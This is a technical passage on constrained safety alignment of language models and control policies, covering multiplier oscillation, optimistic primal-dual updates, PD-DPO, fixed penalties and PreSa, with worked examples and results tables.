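On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, scored by the public Safe RLHF models, best-of-N with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off, so leaving the weights unchanged sacrificed some quality. Methods that apply the score token by token did worse. The closed form describes complete responses, and turning it into a rule for the next token would require averaging over every possible continuation. All of these methods were less helpful than the model they started from, including the strongest, CD-Q, which trains a network to predict the final score from an unfinished response.

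When GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead, changing λ made almost no difference to the results for best-of-N. GPT-4o mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods and values of λ, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini merges the two qualities and recommend the scoring models for testing the trade-off. But those models separate the qualities by design, so agreement with them cannot show that users would notice the difference.

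## Keeping the policy and multiplier updates stable

When a training run updates both the policy and λ, as in Safe RLHF, they can circle the saddle point instead of converging to it. The two-response example from the previous section shows why if we leave out the KL penalty.

### How the updates go round

The first response has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the second has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and the expected cost must be at most −0.5. If p is the probability of the first response, the Lagrangian is

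$$L(p,\lambda)=2p-\lambda(2p-1+0.5)=2p(1-\lambda)+0.5\lambda$$

L is highest at p = 1 when λ is below 1 and at p = 0 when λ is above 1, so the best policy jumps from one response to the other as λ crosses 1. At λ = 1, every p gives the same value. The saddle point is at p = 0.25 and λ = 1, where the expected cost equals the limit.

Suppose a program finds the best policy for the current λ, then updates λ with a step size of 0.2. Starting from λ = 0.95, it produces this cycle:

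| Update | λ | Best p | Expected cost | New λ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0 | −1 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0 | −1 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0 | −1 | 0.95 |

The fifth update repeats the first. Over this four-update cycle, the program picks the first response a quarter of the time. The average cost is −0.5, which is at the limit, and the average reward is 0.5, the best that the limit allows. But none of the four policies is good on its own, because one exceeds the limit by 1.5 and the other three earn no reward. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1, but the policy still jumps between responses.

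Real training moves the policy gradually. With gradient steps of size α, the updates are

$$p\leftarrow p+2\alpha(1-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+2\alpha(p-0.25)$$

If p is too high, the multiplier λ rises. By the time p has come back down to 0.25, λ is well above 1, so p keeps falling. When both updates use the old values, each round of updates multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + 4α²). At α = 0.1, the distance grows by 2 per cent per round and doubles in about 35 rounds. If the update of λ uses the new p instead, p and λ keep circling the saddle point at roughly the same distance. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the general form of the calculation for simultaneous updates.

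The KL penalty damps oscillations in the policy and multiplier updates. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each of two responses half the time, simultaneous updates near the saddle point spiral inwards if α is below about 0.13 and outwards if it is above. Halving β halves that threshold. Li, Ju and Shroff point out that the penalty does not guarantee convergence in general, because the Lagrangian is still linear in λ. Training can still converge, but the result depends on the step sizes.

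### The average policy and the last policy

Suppose training produces policies π₁ to π_K. Average-iterate convergence means that their uniform mixture, which answers with one of the K policies picked at random, approaches the best constrained policy as K grows. Last-iterate convergence means that π_K itself approaches it. In the cycle above, the mixture converges to the best constrained policy but π_K does not.

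A developer normally releases one model, so a guarantee about the mixture gives little assurance about the released model. Serving the mixture would mean keeping every version, and 100 versions of a seven-billion-parameter model need about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the network weights saves space, but in general the averaged network does not behave like the mixture.

The mixture would also be odd to deploy. If a system drew one of the four policies at the start of each conversation, a quarter of conversations would use a policy that always gives the more harmful response, even though the expected cost met the limit. Saving several versions and releasing the best one within the limit, as C-DPO does, is more practical, but in this cycle the only versions within the limit earn no reward.

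### What a neural network changes

Strong duality relies on concavity in the response probabilities, but a network's probabilities depend nonlinearly on its weights, so the problem is not convex in the weights. The network may also be unable to represent a blend of two policies that it can represent individually.

As an extreme case, suppose a network can represent only p = 0 and p = 1. Only p = 0 meets the limit, so the best constrained reward is 0. The dual function, max(0.5λ, 2 − 1.5λ), has a minimum of 0.5 at λ = 1. This leaves a duality gap of 0.5 that no choice of λ can remove.

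*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds the loss for language models by comparing the best constrained value over all policies, P*, with the lowest value of the network's dual function, D_net. The difference is at most proportional to the parametrisation gap, ν, which measures how far a policy can be from the nearest one that the network can represent.

A simplified argument without the KL penalty shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose that for every policy there is a setting of the network whose response probabilities differ from it by at most ν in total. Let rewards lie between −R and R, and let costs minus the limit lie between −C and C. Replacing a policy with its nearest network then lowers the Lagrangian by at most (R + λC)ν. If λ_net minimises the network's dual function, it follows that

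$$0\le P^*-D_{\text{net}}\le (R+\lambda_{\text{net}}C)\,\nu$$

The loss can therefore grow with the multiplier, so strict limits make more demands on the network.

A small difference between these two values does not ensure that the trained policy is within the limit. In the extreme case above, P* and D_net are both 0.5, yet neither available policy earns 0.5 within the limit. The paper therefore also bounds how far the learned policy can fall short on reward and on the constraint. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, has a related result that the duality gap is zero if ν is zero, despite the non-convexity.

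Large language models are flexible, so ν may be small, but a developer cannot easily measure it. ν also describes what the network can represent rather than what training will find. The method in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* reduces the circling by training the policy for each λ before changing λ. According to Li, Ju and Shroff, each of those training runs still solves a non-convex problem only approximately.

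### Adding friction to the multiplier

The usual update adds up every past violation, which engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the oscillation to this rule. Its signature is a delay of a quarter of a cycle between cost and λ, so λ peaks when the cost has already fallen back to the limit. Their remedy adds two terms that respond to the present violation and to its recent change. If e_t is the measured cost minus the limit at update t, a simplified version is

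$$\lambda_t=\max\Bigl(0,\;k_I\sum_{i\le t}e_i+k_P\,e_t+k_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

The proportional term, with weight k_P, raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. In the two-response example, this damps the oscillation even without a KL penalty. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, cost and λ oscillated throughout training under the usual rule, and the new terms reduced the swings. The developer must choose three weights instead of one step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this approach as a remedy for oscillation, alongside newer controllers.

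Another option is to update λ much more slowly than the policy, which early convergence proofs relied on. But Stooke and colleagues note that the policy may then break the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

### Optimistic updates

Li, Ju and Shroff use a prediction instead. Their optimistic primal-dual method, OPD, makes a trial move of the policy and λ, returns to the starting point, and then makes the real move using the trial values. With tildes for trial values and e(π) for a policy's expected cost minus the limit, the multiplier updates are

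$$\tilde\lambda_t=\max\bigl(0,\lambda_t+\eta\,e(\tilde\pi_{t-1})\bigr),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\max\bigl(0,\lambda_t+\eta\,e(\tilde\pi_t)\bigr)$$

The policy moves in the same two stages:

$$\tilde\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\bigl[L(\pi,\tilde\lambda_{t-1})-\mu D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)\bigr],\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\bigl[L(\pi,\tilde\lambda_t)-\mu D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)\bigr]$$

The extra KL term, weighted by μ, keeps each update small. In the example without the usual KL penalty, optimistic gradient steps with α = 0.1 eventually shrink the distance from the saddle point by about 2 per cent per update, whereas ordinary simultaneous steps increase it by 2 per cent.

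The guarantee for OPD applies to the last policy, not the mixture. It assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limit, rewards are bounded, step sizes are suitable, and the reference policy gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability. Under these conditions, an upper bound on the error in the policy and the multiplier shrinks by a constant factor at every update.

The theorem is weaker for neural networks. It requires additional assumptions about how smoothly the policy depends on the weights and how accurate each update is, and it guarantees only that the last policy ends up in a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the update errors and the minimum response probability. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the guarantee may be weak for long responses.

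The paper first tests OPD on a problem with two responses, where the safety limit allows the riskier one at most 30 per cent of the time. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, OPD converges and the ordinary method does not. But ordinary simultaneous updates would also converge near the solution if both step sizes were below about 0.24, so the test shows only that OPD can use larger steps.

Li, Ju and Shroff also tested OPD on a language model, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They trained it with the public Safe RLHF reward and cost models, and deliberately chose steps large enough to destabilise ordinary training. The step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.04 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. OPD ended within the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary method became less safe. The paper uses the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, and does not compare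 OPD with a carefully tuned ordinary run.

This practical version is easy to add to an existing program. It runs PPO for the policy and changes only the multiplier update:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\eta\,(2e_t-e_{t-1})$$

If the violation falls from 2 to 1.2, the update uses 0.4 instead of 1.2. If it falls from 2 to 0.8, the update uses −0.4, so λ starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit. Apart from a constant, these updates add up to the sum of all past violations plus the current one. The rule is therefore integral and proportional control with equal weights, applied to ln λ, and closely resembles the 2020 remedy.

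### Direct primal-dual optimisation

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, train on the safety comparisons directly, without a cost model. Their method, PD-DPO, first uses DPO on the usefulness comparisons to train a policy π_r. The closed-form solution then expresses the difference in cost between two responses through π_r and the policy being sought. For each λ, PD-DPO minimises

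$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_h\mid x)}{\pi(y_h\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}{\pi(y_s\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

where y_h is the response judged more harmful and y_s is the other one. The original reference policy cancels out. What remains is DPO on the safety comparisons with π_r as the reference and a KL strength of β/λ, the same loss as SACPO's safety stage when that stage uses DPO. The new part is a way to update λ, with guarantees for the whole procedure.

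To update λ, PD-DPO estimates the current policy's cost from safety labels on the reference model's responses. If three of four labels on a response say "unsafe", the estimated cost is ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.10. The program multiplies this by the response's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the reference policy, and averages over the N labelled responses:

$$\tilde c_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_k(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\,\hat c_i,\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}\bigl(\lambda_k+\eta\,\tilde c_k,\;\lambda_{\min},\;2\Lambda\bigr)$$

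The program also restricts $\tilde c_k$ to a preset range of costs. The safety limit is 0, and λ_min is positive because the loss divides by λ. Λ is an upper bound on the optimal multiplier, like the one derived in the previous section. Wei and colleagues treat it as a hyperparameter.

The guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model, bounded rewards and costs, and a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. The optimisation error then shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Other error terms depend on the number of labels and on how well the stored comparisons cover the policies' responses. The bound applies to the uniform mixture of all K policies, so PD-DPO does not solve the last-iterate problem. The bound also assumes that every response's probability can be adjusted freely, and Wei and colleagues leave the duality gap for neural networks to future work.

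Coverage matters because the probability ratio in the cost estimate can become very large. The theorem's worst-case bound on this ratio is exp((2R + 4ΛC)/β), where R and C bound the rewards and costs. With R, C and Λ equal to 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 10²⁶. The actual ratios may be far smaller, but a few responses could still dominate the estimate.

Most of the language-model tests keep λ fixed. The table gives average scores from the public Safe RLHF models on that project's test prompts, with costs converted so that lower is safer.

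| Method | Llama3-8B: cost | Llama3-8B: reward | Qwen2.5-7B: cost | Qwen2.5-7B: reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | −0.92 | −5.27 | −3.19 | −0.18 |
| SACPO | 0.22 | −1.39 | −6.83 | 2.29 |
| SafeDPO | −12.97 | 1.11 | −8.06 | 0.77 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | −5.64 | 3.57 | −5.13 | 4.83 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 2 | −12.17 | 2.83 | −7.40 | 2.74 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | −13.63 | 2.65 | −8.33 | 1.73 |

Raising λ lowers both cost and reward, as expected. PD-DPO and SACPO can use the same loss at a given λ, so the large difference between them on Llama3-8B probably comes more from training settings than from the method. Both starting models already had an average cost below the limit of 0, so these rows show the trade-off between cost and reward but are only a weak test of whether the λ update can bring an unsafe model within the limit.

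The version that updates the multiplier during training starts from the λ = 2 model. It trains for less than another hour, uses 1,024 labelled responses, and improves on the fixed settings for Alpaca-7B. This suggests that a developer can first find a reasonable fixed λ, then adjust it with little extra training and labelled data.

Wei and colleagues also propose PD-IPO, which drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It limits the probability that a response is more harmful than one drawn from the reference policy, so the limit is relative to that policy rather than a limit on average cost. A limit of 0.45, for example, allows this in at most 45 per cent of comparisons. PD-IPO scored better than PD-DPO on cost for both models, but its theorem also covers only the mixture.

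### A fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier

If λ never moves, the policy and λ cannot chase each other. Certifiable Safe RLHF, introduced earlier as CS-RLHF, uses a fixed weight on violations alone. With w for this weight, its penalty satisfies

$$w\max\bigl(0,J_C(\pi)-b\bigr)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le w}\lambda\bigl(J_C(\pi)-b\bigr)$$

The fixed penalty is the ordinary Lagrangian term with the worst-case multiplier between 0 and w. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* shows that if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, restricting λ to a bounded range that contains an optimal multiplier λ* leaves the constrained problem unchanged. The fixed penalty can therefore be exact when w is at least λ*, and setting w above λ* rules out ties with policies that violate the constraint.

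In the example without a KL penalty, λ* is 1. With w = 0.9, the best policy always gives the first response and exceeds the limit. With w = 2, the best policy has p = 0.25, which is exactly at the limit. An ordinary fixed weight cannot make that policy the only optimum, because it also rewards reducing the cost below the limit.

A very large w brings the jumps back, this time because of the sharp corner in the penalty. The slope of the objective in p is 2 below the limit and 2 − 2w above it. With w = 30 and a step size of 0.01, one update from just above the limit would lower p by 0.58, all the way to zero, after which p would climb by 0.02 per update.

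The certificate from Pandit and colleagues does not require knowing λ*. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and w is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. That policy also earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit.

However, the proof assumes that the best constrained policy has a non-negative reward. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.9, while the other has a reward of −1 and exactly meets the limit. For a tolerance of 0.5, the theorem requires w = 2. The penalised scores are then 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for the first response and −1 for the second, so the policy with the highest penalised score gives the first response and exceeds the limit by more than the tolerance. Doubling the required w to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof.

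Even the corrected certificate covers only the average learned cost of the ideal policy for the penalised objective. It does not cover errors in the cost model, imperfect training, or individual answers to adversarial prompts. The required weight can also be impractically large. If rewards reach 10 and the tolerance is 0.05 on CS-RLHF's cost scale of 0 to 1, the original condition requires w = 200. In the paper's test, w = 30 already moved all responses into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful.

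Pandit and colleagues give a separate guarantee for best-of-N sampling when candidates are scored by r − w·max(0, c − b). If at least one candidate is within the limit b, a large enough w ensures that the selected answer's learned cost c exceeds b by at most ε. The guarantee applies to each answer, but it relies on the same assumption about rewards and on an accurate cost model. In a test with ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 73 CS-RLHF answers both safe and helpful, compared with 44 for Safe RLHF.

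The paper also separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of its new cost model. Human evaluators judged answers to a random sample of the paper's own test prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of safe answers, with the percentage both safe and helpful in brackets.

| Cost model | Moving multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0 (59.2) | 70.3 (63.0) |
| CS-RLHF | 75.3 (65.6) | 93.6 (90.3) |

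The fixed penalty did better with both cost models, which is the best evidence in its favour. But the two cost models use very different scales. CS-RLHF's costs lie between 0 and 1, so violations are numerically small, and a step size that suited Safe RLHF could make λ rise too slowly. Retuning the moving multiplier for the new scale would make the comparison fairer.

### Diagnosing a training run

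A log of λ, the measured cost and usefulness can help narrow down the cause of unstable training. λ can rise steadily for a while even when the limit is within reach. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the sum of past violations grows fast when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces the sum with a weighted average. If the violation stays at 2, the sum reaches 100 after 50 updates, whereas an average starting from zero never exceeds 2. However, the average shrinks toward zero once the cost returns to the limit, so λ can stay positive only while some violation remains. Capping the ordinary multiplier avoids this problem if the cap is above λ*.

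In the table, the checks on fresh answers need human safety labels, because a faulty cost model can produce a reassuring log.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| λ grows without stopping | The limit is stricter than any available policy can meet, or the cost model rates safe answers as unsafe. | Measure the cost of a policy that refuses every risky request. If it exceeds the limit, correct the cost model's zero point or relax the limit. If it does not, put a ceiling on λ and train for longer. |
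| λ stays at or near zero | The policy may already meet the limit, in which case nothing is wrong. Otherwise the cost model underestimates harm, or a logarithmic update is too slow to raise a tiny λ. | Label a sample of fresh answers. If they are unsafe, retrain the cost model. If the measured cost is above the limit, restart with a larger λ or use the additive update. |
| λ and cost cycle, with λ peaking about a quarter of a cycle after cost | The steps are too large for the friction that the KL penalty provides. | Reduce the step size for λ, add a proportional or optimistic term, or increase β. Test saved versions separately instead of releasing the last one automatically. |
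| Cost and usefulness fall together | If cost is far below the limit, λ is too high or falling too slowly. If cost is near the limit, the limit may require the sacrifice, or the cost model may penalise harmless answers. | In the first case, lower λ or a fixed weight. In the second, label the refused and low-scoring answers, then correct the cost model or reconsider the limit. |

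## Learning directly from stored comparisons and safety labels

PreSa, which Gong and colleagues developed for control tasks, trains a single network on stored usefulness comparisons and safety labels. It needs no reward or cost model, but it still has a constraint and a multiplier. The part that learns from comparisons comes from contrastive preference learning. The safety part adapts KTO, the algorithm that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

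### Judging a clip by its regret

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, and it starts 10 steps away. In one three-step clip, it walks towards the goal and ends 7 steps away. In another, it walks the other way and ends 13 steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a Bradley-Terry model based on summed rewards predicts that people will pick each clip half the time.

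Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume instead that people compare the segments' summed advantages, the alternative to summed rewards mentioned at the start. Regret is the negative of this sum. Let V\*(s) be the best total reward obtainable from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the best total after taking action a there first. The advantage is A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). If σ⁺ is the preferred segment and σ⁻ the other one, the model is

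$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\operatorname{logistic}\Bigl(\sum_{\sigma^+}A^*(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\sigma^-}A^*(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)$$

This leaves out the discount factor, which PreSa sets to 1. When each action has a predictable effect, the advantages in a clip add up to its rewards plus the change in V\* from its first state to its last. In the example, V\* is −10 at the start of both clips. It is −7 at the end of the first clip, so the advantages sum to −3 + 3 = 0. It is −13 at the end of the second, so they sum to −3 − 3 = −6. The model now predicts that people will prefer the first clip 99.8 per cent of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that regret describes real human preferences better than summed rewards do.

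### Replacing the advantage with the policy

Learning A\* and then extracting a policy from it would take two stages. Contrastive preference learning needs only one, because the closed form used earlier for language models also holds at each state of a control task. With a KL penalty of strength α at every step, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

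V\* now includes the KL charge and does the job of the normalising constant Z. An advantage can therefore be positive, which happens whenever the best policy takes an action more often than the reference policy does. If S(σ) is the sum of the log-ratios over a segment, the loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log\operatorname{logistic}\bigl(\alpha\,S(\sigma^+)-\alpha\,S(\sigma^-)\bigr),\qquad S(\sigma)=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

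DPO is the special case in which each segment is one action and both segments start from the same state, which makes the term that depends only on the prompt cancel. Two driving clips usually start and end in different states, so a model based on summed rewards would leave the values of those four states in the formula. The regret model avoids this because each advantage already accounts for those values.

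Hejna and colleagues prove that minimising this loss recovers the best policy, given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model. With a finite dataset, very different policies can fit equally well. Suppose a state has three actions, and people have compared only the first two, choosing each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these comparisons perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action that nobody judged. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the rejected segment less weight, which favours policies that give stored actions higher probability. PreSa's objective does not include this correction.

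Contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six simulated robot-arm tasks in the paper's main experiments. One earlier method learned a reward from the comparisons and then ran offline reinforcement learning. When learning from images, the contrastive method trained 1.6 times as fast as this reward-learning method, with less than a quarter of the parameters. A program generated the comparisons from the regret of an expert policy, so they matched the method's assumption that preferences reflect regret. Results with real human comparisons were mixed. The contrastive method scored 109 against the reward-learning method's 89 on one dataset of a hopping robot, but 48 against 72 on one of a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed rules that regret does not describe well.

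Gong and colleagues use the regret model too, but in the simulated tasks a program ranks segments by summed reward. They justify this by noting that the advantage is a reshaped version of the reward and leads to the same best policy. However, comparing segments by reward can still give different results from comparing them by advantage. The two robot clips above tie on reward but differ by 6 in total advantage.

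### A safety classifier inside the policy

PreSa takes its approach to safety labels from *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). KTO builds on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people treat an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. KTO applies this to a response's log-ratio, which should be above the reference point for a good response and below it for a bad one.

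PreSa does the same with segments. It multiplies S(σ) by a scale β and subtracts a reference point z, the average of βS over the stored segments. With y = +1 for a safe segment and y = −1 for an unsafe one, the probability of classifying the label correctly is

$$p(y\mid\sigma;\pi)=\operatorname{logistic}\bigl(y\,[\beta S(\sigma)-z]\bigr)$$

β isn't the strength of the KL penalty here. It only sets how quickly the probability changes with the score. The classifier has no parameters of its own, so the only way to classify a segment as safe is to make its actions more likely, relative to the reference policy, than those of the average segment. One label covers the whole segment. If a car collides once in 64 steps and the segment gets an unsafe label, training pushes down the probability of all 64 actions, including the sensible ones.

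PreSa's reference point, the average score over stored segments, is simpler than KTO's. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is never negative, and estimate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. PreSa's average can be negative, and it depends on the mix of labels. Suppose all segments with the same label have the same score. If half the segments are safe, a mean probability of 0.95 requires a gap of 5.9 between safe and unsafe scores. If 80 per cent are unsafe, the required gap is about 13.5, because the average is closer to the unsafe scores.

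Neither method lets gradients pass through the reference point z, so z is constant within each step. But it still changes with the scores between steps. If a policy made all stored segments less likely by the same factor, every score and z would fall by the same amount, and the comparison loss and label probabilities would not change. The safety labels therefore don't rule out the problem in the three-action example, where most of the probability goes to an action missing from the data.

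### The constrained problem and its training loop

PreSa looks for the policy that best fits the comparisons, provided that the mean label probability is at least δ:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log P_\pi(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid\sigma;\pi)\bigr]\ge\delta$$

The negative log preference likelihood takes the place of the reward, and the label probability takes the place of the cost. The Lagrangian is

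$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log P_\pi(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)\bigr]+\lambda\Bigl(\delta-\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid\sigma;\pi)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Training then goes as follows:

1. Train the policy to imitate the actions in all the stored segments, safe and unsafe. This is behaviour cloning. Keep a frozen copy as the reference policy.
2. Draw a batch of labelled pairs, and compute S for each segment and the reference point z.
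3. Take one gradient step that changes the policy to lower the Lagrangian.
4. Add a small multiple of δ minus the mean label probability to λ, and set λ to zero if it would become negative.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Immediately after cloning, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every score is zero and every label probability is 0.5. For BulletGym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that includes BallRun and DroneRun, Gong and colleagues use 30,000 cloning steps, a δ of 0.95 and a rate of 0.005, so λ starts by rising 0.00225 per update. For SafetyGym, another suite, they use 60,000 cloning steps, a δ of 0.9 and a rate of 0.0005. The policy for both suites is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

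Mistakes in the labels may make the constraint impossible to meet. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random, and the network can't memorise the wrong ones. Even a policy that separates safe from unsafe behaviour perfectly then has a mean label probability of at most 0.9. With δ = 0.95, the multiplier therefore keeps rising and the comparisons lose their influence. An error rate of one in ten is realistic, since independent mistakes at that rate would explain the level of agreement on safety labels in BeaverTails.

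### One pair worked through

Suppose a batch contains one pair, with a summed log-ratio of 5 for the safe segment and 1 for the unsafe one. Over 64 steps, a sum of 5 means the policy gives each recorded action about 8 per cent more probability than the reference policy does. Let α = 0.2 and β = 1, as in BulletGym, and let the reference point be 2.

The safe segment is 3 above the reference point, so its label probability is logistic(3) = 0.953. The unsafe segment is 1 below it, which gives logistic(1) = 0.731. The mean is 0.842, which is 0.108 short of 0.95. Multiplying that gap by the rate of 0.005 gives an increase in λ of about 0.0005.

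The comparison loss uses the same sums, scaled by α instead of β, which gives 1 and 0.2, a difference of 0.8. The loss is −log logistic(0.8) = 0.371 if the labeller preferred the safe segment and −log logistic(−0.8) = 1.171 if the labeller preferred the unsafe one.

When the labeller prefers the safe segment, both terms of the Lagrangian raise its score and lower the score of the unsafe one. They conflict when the labeller prefers the unsafe segment, perhaps because it shows a faster drive. The comparison then pushes the unsafe score up and the safe score down, each with a strength of 0.138, while the safety term pushes the other way in proportion to λ. The table shows the net push on each score, with z fixed:

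| λ | Push on safe segment | Push on unsafe segment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.138 | +0.138 |
| 1 | −0.115 | +0.040 |
| 3 | −0.070 | −0.157 |
| 7 | +0.020 | −0.550 |

Training makes the unsafe segment less likely once λ passes 1.4, but it doesn't make the safe one more likely until λ passes 6.1. Between those values, both segments become less likely, because the safe segment is already well above the reference point, where the logistic curve is nearly flat, so the safety term has little effect on it. If λ started at zero and the scores stayed the same, λ would take about 2,600 updates to reach 1.4.

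Because α is low, such a conflict adds only a moderate comparison loss. To give both labels a probability of 0.95, the safe segment has to score 5.9 higher than the unsafe one. If the labeller preferred the unsafe segment, the comparison loss is 1.45, compared with 5.89 if α were 1. The BulletGym settings therefore favour the safety labels even before λ has grown.

### From every segment to the average

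Gong and colleagues define acceptable policies as those that classify every segment correctly with probability at least δ, but their optimisation problem only requires the mean probability across segments to reach δ. They do not discuss this change, which is similar to the move from a hard constraint to an average one in Safe RLHF. A separate multiplier for each of 20,000 segments would be hard to train, and one wrong label could make the strict version impossible to satisfy.

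With δ = 0.95, the strict condition requires every segment to be at least 2.94 away from the reference point on the correct side. The weaker condition requires only an average of 0.95, which the policy can reach even if it gets 5 per cent of the labels completely wrong, provided that it is nearly certain of the rest. In a dataset of 20,000 segments, up to 1,000 unsafe ones could become much more likely than under the reference policy.

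Training also does little to correct the worst of these mistakes. The safety term's push on a segment is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the reference point. For an unsafe segment that scores 5 above it, the push is about 38 times weaker, and at 10 above it is about 5,500 times weaker. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KTO. They point out that ignoring an example that is very hard to classify is sensible if its label is wrong, but that it may also be one the policy most needs to learn from. When they replaced KTO's curve with a logarithmic one, which keeps pushing on badly misclassified examples, the language model's scores fell by 9.4 and 11.0 points on two reasoning benchmarks. But those benchmarks measure usefulness, and a rare, badly misclassified crash may matter more than a rare bad answer to a maths problem.

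In the version they train, Gong and colleagues also weight safe and unsafe segments differently. The total weight of the safe segments is η times that of the unsafe ones, with η = 0.1 in BulletGym and 2 in SafetyGym, and the constraint applies to the weighted mean. In BulletGym, the unsafe segments have ten elevenths of the weight, so if the policy classifies all of them with near certainty, the safe ones need a mean probability of only 0.45. In SafetyGym, the safe segments have two thirds of the weight and δ is 0.9, so if the policy classifies all the safe segments with near certainty, the unsafe ones need a mean probability of only 0.7.

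The weights don't necessarily make up for an unbalanced dataset either. At the strictest limit in BallRun, η = 0.1 increases the unsafe segments' combined influence from about four times that of the safe ones to ten times. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that language models usually did best when good outputs had 1 to 1.5 times the combined influence of bad ones, but suggested a ratio below 1 where avoiding bad outputs matters most.

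### Moving away from unsafe actions

A control policy chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. PreSa's network outputs one recommended action for each state, and training treats the policy as a bell curve of fixed width around it. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a recorded action is minus the squared distance from the recommended one. Writing μ(s) for the policy's recommendation and μ_ref(s) for the reference policy's, the constants cancel in the log-ratio:

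$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t\Bigl(\lVert\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)-a_t\rVert^2-\lVert\mu(s_t)-a_t\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

A segment's score is highest when the policy reproduces the segment's actions exactly. This maximum equals the reference policy's total squared error on the segment, which is often small because the reference policy learned to imitate the same data. The score falls as the policy moves away from the recorded actions, and it has no lower limit unless the network restricts its outputs to a fixed range. Gong and colleagues do not specify whether it does.

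Suppose two 64-step driving clips pass through almost the same states. In the safe clip the car steers at 0.5 throughout, and in the unsafe clip it steers at 0. Behaviour cloning gives a reference policy that steers at 0.25, halfway between. If these two clips are the whole dataset, both have the same label probability, which depends on the new policy's steering as follows:

| Policy's steering | Safe score S | Unsafe score S | Label probability, β = 1 | Label probability, β = 0.2 |
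|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.35 | 2.56 | −3.84 | 0.961 | 0.655 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | −12.00 | 1.000 | 0.832 |
| 0.60 | 3.36 | −19.04 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| 1.00 | −12.00 | −60.00 | 1.000 | 0.992 |

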